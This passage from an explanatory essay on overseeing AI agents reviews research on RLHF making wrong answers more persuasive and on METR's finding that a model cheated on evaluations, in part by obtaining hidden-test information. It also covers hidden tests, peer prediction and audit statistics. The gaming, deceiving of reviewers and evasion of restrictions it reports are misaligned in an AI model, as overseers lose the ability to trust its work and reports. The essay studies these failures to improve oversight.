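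For the railway, the method would have to establish that the engineer approved the one-minute rule because she believed passengers would still pay for every ticket. The developer could then reward that outcome instead of the rule. The method would also have to find out that passengers don't pay for every ticket under the rule. If it could do that reliably, the engineer could have used the same information when she reviewed the change.

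### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training on approval affects people's error rates. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages, using rewards from models that predicted human judgments. They also trained small language models to write programs, using rewards from the two simplest tests for each task, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

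People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, which they could run. The false acceptance rates in the table cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | False acceptance rate before training | After training |
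| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, from judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from general preferences between chatbot replies | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct work barely changed, so most of the extra approvals were mistakes. If half of the programs were correct and the reviewers accepted all of those, the rise in the last row would lower the share of accepted programs that are correct from 77% to 68%.

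The reviewers were at least as careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. When it argued for a wrong answer to one of the questions, it invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less often.

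Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs from the model's internal activations. Their method was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own model. An overseer who tests a detector only on planted faults may overrate it. The railway runs the same risk if it tests its own checks that way.

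The models had about 7 billion parameters and the reviewers had little time, so the figures don't show how often today's agents mislead an engineer who has an hour. The best evidence that the reward caused the problem is a comparison in which Wen and colleagues rewarded models for work that was actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

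### When cheating decides the score

By 2026, test gaming was common enough to make a leading model hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on software tasks of different lengths. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software.

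| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest of the three figures with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and the highest with nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

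METR's post doesn't give the share of attempts that involved cheating. The 24-fold range shows how much the result depends on finding the attempts that did. It doesn't measure how often a model cheats in ordinary work, since METR believes that the instructions and the wording of a task also affect this. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions.

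An overseer who counted only passing tests would get the result in the last row of the table. The same would happen to the railway if an agent could find out what would pass the acceptance tests and the engineer looked only at the test results.

### Ways to reduce gaming

A hidden test can catch faulty work that passes the visible tests. Suppose the railway's visible tests accept 5% of faulty changes, and a hidden test misses a fifth of those. If one in ten of the agent's changes is correct and neither test rejects correct changes, adding the hidden test raises the share of accepted changes that are correct from 69% to 92%. Stroebl and colleagues' larger test sets similarly exposed faulty programs that had passed the original tests.

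The engineer can use the hidden test on every attempt without weakening it, as long as the agent starts afresh each time. If the agent learns which test failed and revises its code, its attempts are no longer independent, and it may fix the symptom the test detects without fixing the fault. The agent must also have no access to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated by obtaining information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

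Changes to training have also reduced gaming. Wen and colleagues' models misled people less when the reward was based on the correct answers, but developers often don't have those answers. In the debate experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the reward didn't use the correct answers, and adding a critic still closed almost half of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

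A developer can also keep training the check while the agent changes. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a verifier trained this way can make a collection of weak step-by-step reasoning models more reliable, even if they adapt to its earlier verdicts. A verifier trained only on a perfect verifier's past decisions may need far more examples to do as well. The proof assumes that the weak models meet a minimum standard, and finding less demanding conditions is still an open problem.

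A fall in detected cheating is hard to interpret because training may have taught the model either to cheat less or to hide its cheating better. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and would worry more about a later model that visibly misbehaved much less. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. If developers penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to leave it out and cheat anyway.

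The railway's engineer can at least track what share of the changes that pass the visible tests then fail the hidden one. If that share rises with a new version of the agent while the tasks stay much the same, passing the visible tests is probably weaker evidence of correct work than it was before. If the share falls, the agent may have improved, or it may now be making mistakes that the hidden test misses too.

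## Whether error rates can be known without the right answers

Even if the engineer tracks failures on the hidden test, she doesn't know how many faulty changes that test misses. She could check it against a third test, but she wouldn't know how many faulty changes the third test misses either.

In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) ask what an overseer could learn about error rates from the evidence a system produces, even with unlimited data. In their setting, AI agents screen items such as papers or software changes for an expert, who judges only the items they pass.

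### Agreement fits any accuracy

Suppose several AI reviewers judge each change, and their verdicts are related to correctness only through a shared way of representing the change, Z. For example, they may all sort changes into those that look clean and those that look risky. Let Y be 1 if a change is correct, and let A be 1 if some rule for combining the verdicts, such as a majority vote, passes it. For each value z of the representation, define

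g(z) = P(A = 1 | Z = z)

η(z) = P(Y = 1 | Z = z)

So g is how often the rule passes changes that look a certain way, and η is how often such changes are correct. Chang and Zhang prove that for any number of reviewers, the verdicts fit every accuracy between the average of min(g, 1 − g) and the average of max(g, 1 − g). In plain steps:

1. Among changes that look alike, the verdict and correctness are independent, because the reviewers have no other information about correctness.
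2. The rule is right if it passes a correct change or rejects an incorrect one, which has probability gη + (1 − g)(1 − η).
3. The verdicts depend on Z but not on η, so the overseer would see the same pattern of verdicts whatever η was.
4. The accuracy in step 2 is 1 − g if η is 0, and g if η is 1. Values of η in between give every accuracy in between. Taking the worse end for every z and averaging gives the bottom of the range, and taking the better end gives the top.

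If the verdict depends only on Z, g is always 0 or 1, and the range runs from 0% to 100%. For example, reviewers who pass every change that looks clean and reject every change that looks risky always agree with each other. Their verdicts are the same whether the clean-looking changes are the correct ones, which makes the reviewers always right, or the faulty ones, which makes them always wrong.

More reviewers with the same representation add no information about η, and they can widen the range of possible accuracies. Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of clean-looking changes and 10% of risky-looking ones, and departs from this pattern independently of the others. One reviewer's accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, while the accuracy of a majority vote of three could be anywhere from 2.8% to 97.2%, because the vote matches appearance more often than a single reviewer does.

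The theorem also means that Dawid and Skene's procedure can, at best, estimate how well each check detects some hidden property that explains why the checks agree. The overseer has to assume that this property is correctness and can't use the verdicts to test that assumption.

If reviewers did well on old changes with known faults, it is hard to believe that their accuracy is 0% on new ones. But the evidence for this comes only from the old changes, where somebody knew the answers, and not from the reviewers' verdicts on the new ones.

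### Selective labels

An expert who judges everything the agents accept can correct their false acceptances, but she learns nothing about what they rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, learns which borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

Chang and Zhang's example is an imaginary conference with 1,000 submissions. Three AI reviewers nominate papers, and human experts judge every paper with at least one nomination. The reviewers nominate 200 papers between them, and the experts accept 120. If a good paper is one the experts would accept, then

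share of good papers found = 120 / (120 + good papers missed)

Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 submissions might be good. The reviewers could therefore have found anywhere from 13% (120/920) to 100% of the good papers, which puts their false rejection rate between 0% and 87%. Their false acceptance rate is just as uncertain, because the 80 bad papers they nominated could be anywhere from 9% (80/880) to 100% of the bad papers submitted.

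### What overlap between reviewers adds

The experts' verdicts are more informative if the conference records who nominated each paper. Of the 120 good papers, each reviewer alone nominated 30, each pair of reviewers nominated another 6, and all three nominated the remaining 12.

Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch have marks. If few do, the first catch missed most of the fish.

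Of the good papers that reviewer 3 didn't nominate, reviewer 2 nominated 36, and reviewer 1 nominated 6 of those, or one in six. Reviewer 1 also nominated 30 that reviewer 2 missed. If reviewer 1 found one in six of those too, then reviewer 2 missed 180, and nobody found the other 150. The three reviewers would then have found 120 of the 270 good papers, or 44%.

This calculation treats the two reviewers as independent. If they tend to like the same papers, reviewer 1 finds less than a sixth of what reviewer 2 missed, and more than 150 good papers are missing. Chang and Zhang therefore assume only that, among good papers the third reviewer missed, a nomination by one of the other two doesn't make a nomination by the other less likely. The share of good papers found is then between 13% and 44%.

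The assumption holds if some good papers are easier to recognise than others and every reviewer finds the easier ones more often. Researchers have measured shared errors between language models, which makes this plausible. But the assumption can fail when reviewers specialise. If one nominates only theoretical papers and another only experimental ones, their nominations will never overlap, even if together they miss nothing. And overlap can't raise the 13%, because there may be good papers that none of the three would nominate.

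The railway could apply the same method to faults. Suppose two AI reviewers each report 20 real faults in a large change, and 4 of the faults appear in both reports. Under the same assumption, both reviewers missed about 16 × 16 / 4 = 64 faults or more. A common-mode failure would make the true number higher.

### One more reviewer or an audit

The conference has room for 200 more expert reviews and could use some of them to check the papers that a fourth AI reviewer nominates. If that reviewer is interchangeable with the others, it should add at most about 30 good papers. Reviewer 3 found 30 that reviewers 1 and 2 had missed, so a fourth reviewer would also find about 30 that they had missed, but reviewer 3 may already have found some of these. A different kind of reviewer could add more.

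The conference could instead run an audit, in which experts judge a random sample of the 800 papers nobody nominated. Let a be the share of items the agents passed, ε the acceptable error and δ the chance of a larger one. A general inequality due to Hoeffding shows that a sample of size n is large enough if

n ≥ (1 − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With a = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives 473 papers. An exact calculation for a group of 800 papers gives only 192. Reviewing that many is enough to estimate the number of missed good papers to within 5 percentage points of all submissions, or 50 papers, with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of AI reviewers.

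| Evidence | Assumption about the reviewers | Good papers missed | Share of good papers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' verdicts on the 200 nominated papers | None | 0 to 800 | 13% to 100% |
| The same verdicts, with a record of who nominated what | A nomination by one doesn't make another less likely | 150 to 800 | 13% to 44% |
| An audit of 192 other papers that finds 36 good ones | None | 100 to 200 | 38% to 55% |

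The audit would use almost the whole budget, while the fourth reviewer needs expert reviews only for its new nominations. But if the assumption about overlap is right, the audit should also find at least 36 good papers, more than the fourth reviewer could be expected to add. The audit can also test that assumption. If the experts found only 5 good papers in the sample, the estimated number of missed papers would be about 21, far too few to be consistent with the 150 estimated from the overlap.

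The railway needs to audit accepted changes as well as rejected ones, because nobody fully reviews either. Suppose its checks accept 820 of 1,000 changes. In the three situations that looked identical at the start, the number of faulty changes among those 820 is 60, none and 270. A careful reviewer who examined a random sample of 100 accepted changes would find about 7 faulty changes in the first situation, none in the second and 33 in the third.

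### Paying reviewers for informative reports

Chang and Zhang take the reviewers' verdicts as given. Another approach gives the reviewers a reason to report what they really think, even though nobody can check it. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced for people who rate products and vendors, each rater's reward depends on how well her report predicts another rater's report. One such rule is

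score = log₂ P(peer's report | own report) − log₂ P(peer's report)

The score is positive if knowing the reviewer's report made the peer's report easier to predict. Suppose half of the railway's changes are sound, and two reviewers each independently form the right impression 80% of the time. If both report honestly, they agree on 68% of changes. A reviewer then scores log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 when the peer agrees and log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.64 when the peer disagrees. The table shows the average score when the peer is honest.

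| What the reviewer reports | Chance that the peer agrees | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its honest impression | 68% | +0.10 |
| "Sound" every time | 50% | −0.10 |
| The opposite of its impression | 32% | −0.30 |

If one reviewer is honest, the other therefore scores best by being honest too. This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But there are other equilibria. If both reviewers report the opposite of their impressions, they still agree 68% of the time and score the same as honest reviewers. If both always report "sound", each scores 0.44, more than four times the honest average.

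Having an expert supply the probabilities can remove the second problem. If the expert knows that both reviewers always report "sound", the peer's report is no surprise and the score is zero. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proves that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty if the participants and experts all hold the same beliefs about how the answers are related. However, the proof allows each participant to use only its own answer. If two reviewers instead call the shorter half of all changes sound, they always agree. If the expert knows this, each reviewer scores 1, ten times the honest average.

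*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) addresses a different worry, that rewards for matching others will silence a minority. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of reviewers report a fault when the group predicted 15%, reporting the fault scores log₂(0.30/0.15) = 1, even though most reviewers disagree. A few reviewers who had thought of the second ticket could therefore score well. According to *Collective Revelation*, the method assumes that each person's belief comes from an independent random event and that everyone knows how likely the possible events are.

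All of these rules reward honesty, but an honest reviewer can be wrong. If every reviewer sincerely thinks the one-minute rule is a sensible solution, they will all report that and score well.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues tested their rule on language models, with another model as the expert supplying the probabilities. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training worked better than training on verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge model. In other tests, the rule separated honest from deceptive models better when the expert was much smaller than those models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't predict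 an answer by itself, so it relies more on the other model's report.

The scores are much less useful for judging whether a particular answer is right. With a half-billion-parameter expert, their correlation with correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones, while an ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That can't be the whole explanation, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8. Averages over whole subjects did better in some fields, such as mathematics, where the correlation was 0.80, but in general knowledge it was −0.56.

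The test of other equilibria also gave mixed results. When two or three of four participants answered deceptively, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A smaller expert still scored the honest participants higher when two deceived, but its results were inconsistent when three did. Because the choice of expert matters this much, Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on tasks with known answers and keeping the best, which means the overseer still needs some right answers.

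### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement between judges supports firmer conclusions about their error rates than agreement does. Suppose two judges give opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 changes. One of them must be wrong each time, so they make at least 30 errors in total, and at least one judge makes 15 or more. If the railway requires every judge to be right 90% of the time, it can tell that at least one falls short without knowing any right answers. If the two had agreed on all 100 changes, the railway could not conclude anything about their error rates, because they could both be right or both be wrong on each one.

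*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this into a general method. A program goes through every possible count of each kind of right answer and checks whether all the judges could meet the required accuracy. It raises an alarm if they couldn't under any of those counts. The alarm can't show which judge is at fault or detect judges that agree on a mistake. An earlier version, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), applies the idea to language models that grade another model's arithmetic.

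In the main example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and called each pair a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that at least one grader must be right less than 50% of the time on one of the three kinds of pair. A companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), puts the alarm threshold at 46%. But one possible set of right answers shows that the published counts don't support either figure.

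| First grader | Second grader | Pairs | Possible right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 3 | A |
| A | B | 2 | A |
| Tie | A | 1 | A |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | B | 6 | B for five, tie for one |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

With these answers, the first grader is right on 5 of 6 wins for A, 10 of 15 wins for B and all 4 ties. The second is right on 4 of 6, all 15 and 3 of 4, respectively. Both are right on at least two-thirds of each kind of pair, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off. Human votes did show that each grader was below 50% on at least one kind, but this could not be concluded without the votes. The general method is still sound, and an overseer can run it on verdicts she already has.

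### Setting a threshold from a labelled sample

An overseer with some right answers can use them to decide which work to accept without review. *READY or Not* demonstrates this with 16 agents and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence, and the researchers had reference answers. For a target reliability of 76%, the procedure was:

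1. Divide the cases at random into two halves of 375.
2. On the first half, find the confidence threshold that sends the fewest cases to human review while keeping the combined reliability of agent and reviewers at 81% or more.
3. Fix the threshold.
4. On the second half, estimate the combined reliability and calculate a lower bound with 95% confidence.
5. Approve the arrangement only if the lower bound is at least 76%.

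The threshold that does best on the first half probably does so partly by luck, so the overseer needs to test it on fresh cases. The extra 5 points in step 2 allow for that luck. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds passed the final test with the margin, compared with only 46% without it. The table shows five of the agents.

| Agent | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer accuracy needed |
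| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Fails at any level |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

The first two agents are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review because its confidence predicts its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2's estimated reliability is above the target, but 375 cases are too few to rule out a true reliability below it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and none of them worked as a threshold, so every case would need review.

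These results assume that reviewers settle 90% of their cases correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna would fail if the true figure were 88%. Reviewers may also do worse than usual here, because the procedure sends them the cases the agent was least sure about. No arrangement in the study could exceed 90%, and a target of 85% required reviewing more than nine cases in ten with every agent. The railway would want a much higher target for its payment service, so it would first need better reviewers.

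The 95% confidence applies to one agent and one threshold chosen in advance. If the railway tests twenty agents that all fall just short of its target, about one will pass by luck. If an agent fails, the railway can't adjust the threshold and retest the agent on the same cases. It also can't count five attempts at one task as five cases, because repeated attempts show little about how the agent performs on other tasks.

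### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee covers only tasks like those in the sample. Suppose 95% of accepted changes are correct on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. If 90% of the accepted changes in a month come from easy tasks, an audit that month will find that 91.5% are correct. If the share from easy tasks later drops to half, the figure falls to 77.5%, even though the agent and the checks haven't changed. The railway can keep separate figures for easy and hard tasks and weight them by the new proportions, but it has no figure for a kind of task it has never audited.

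*READY or Not* recommends rerunning the agent on the cases after any material change to the agent, its tools or its tasks. If only the target or the assumed quality of human review changes, the overseer can recalculate from the old results. The agent's stated confidence is especially suspect after further training, because the agent produces it. If developers reward work that gets through without review, they may teach the agent to sound sure.

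Fallible auditors are a more basic problem. Chang and Zhang avoid it by defining a good paper as one the experts would accept, so their audit measures agreement with the experts. An engineer who audits software can be wrong about whether it works. If she misses 30% of faults and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound changes, then when 2% of changes are faulty she will report

0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.3%

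which is more than three times the true rate. If she never reported false faults, she would find only 1.4%. A larger sample would make either wrong figure more precise. Correcting it requires her own error rates, which the railway could estimate from planted faults or by comparing her verdicts with the bank's records. If she and the AI reviewers judge changes by the same appearance, the agreement theorem applies to her as well.

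Rare failures are hard to measure even with perfect auditors. If 299 randomly chosen changes contain no fault, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of changes are faulty. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 are faulty, she would need about 30,000 audits that find no fault. At an hour per audit, working six hours every day, she would need almost 14 years. She could sample the riskiest changes more heavily and adjust the estimate for this, but only if she knew in advance which changes were risky, and a change that ignores a second identical charge may not look risky.
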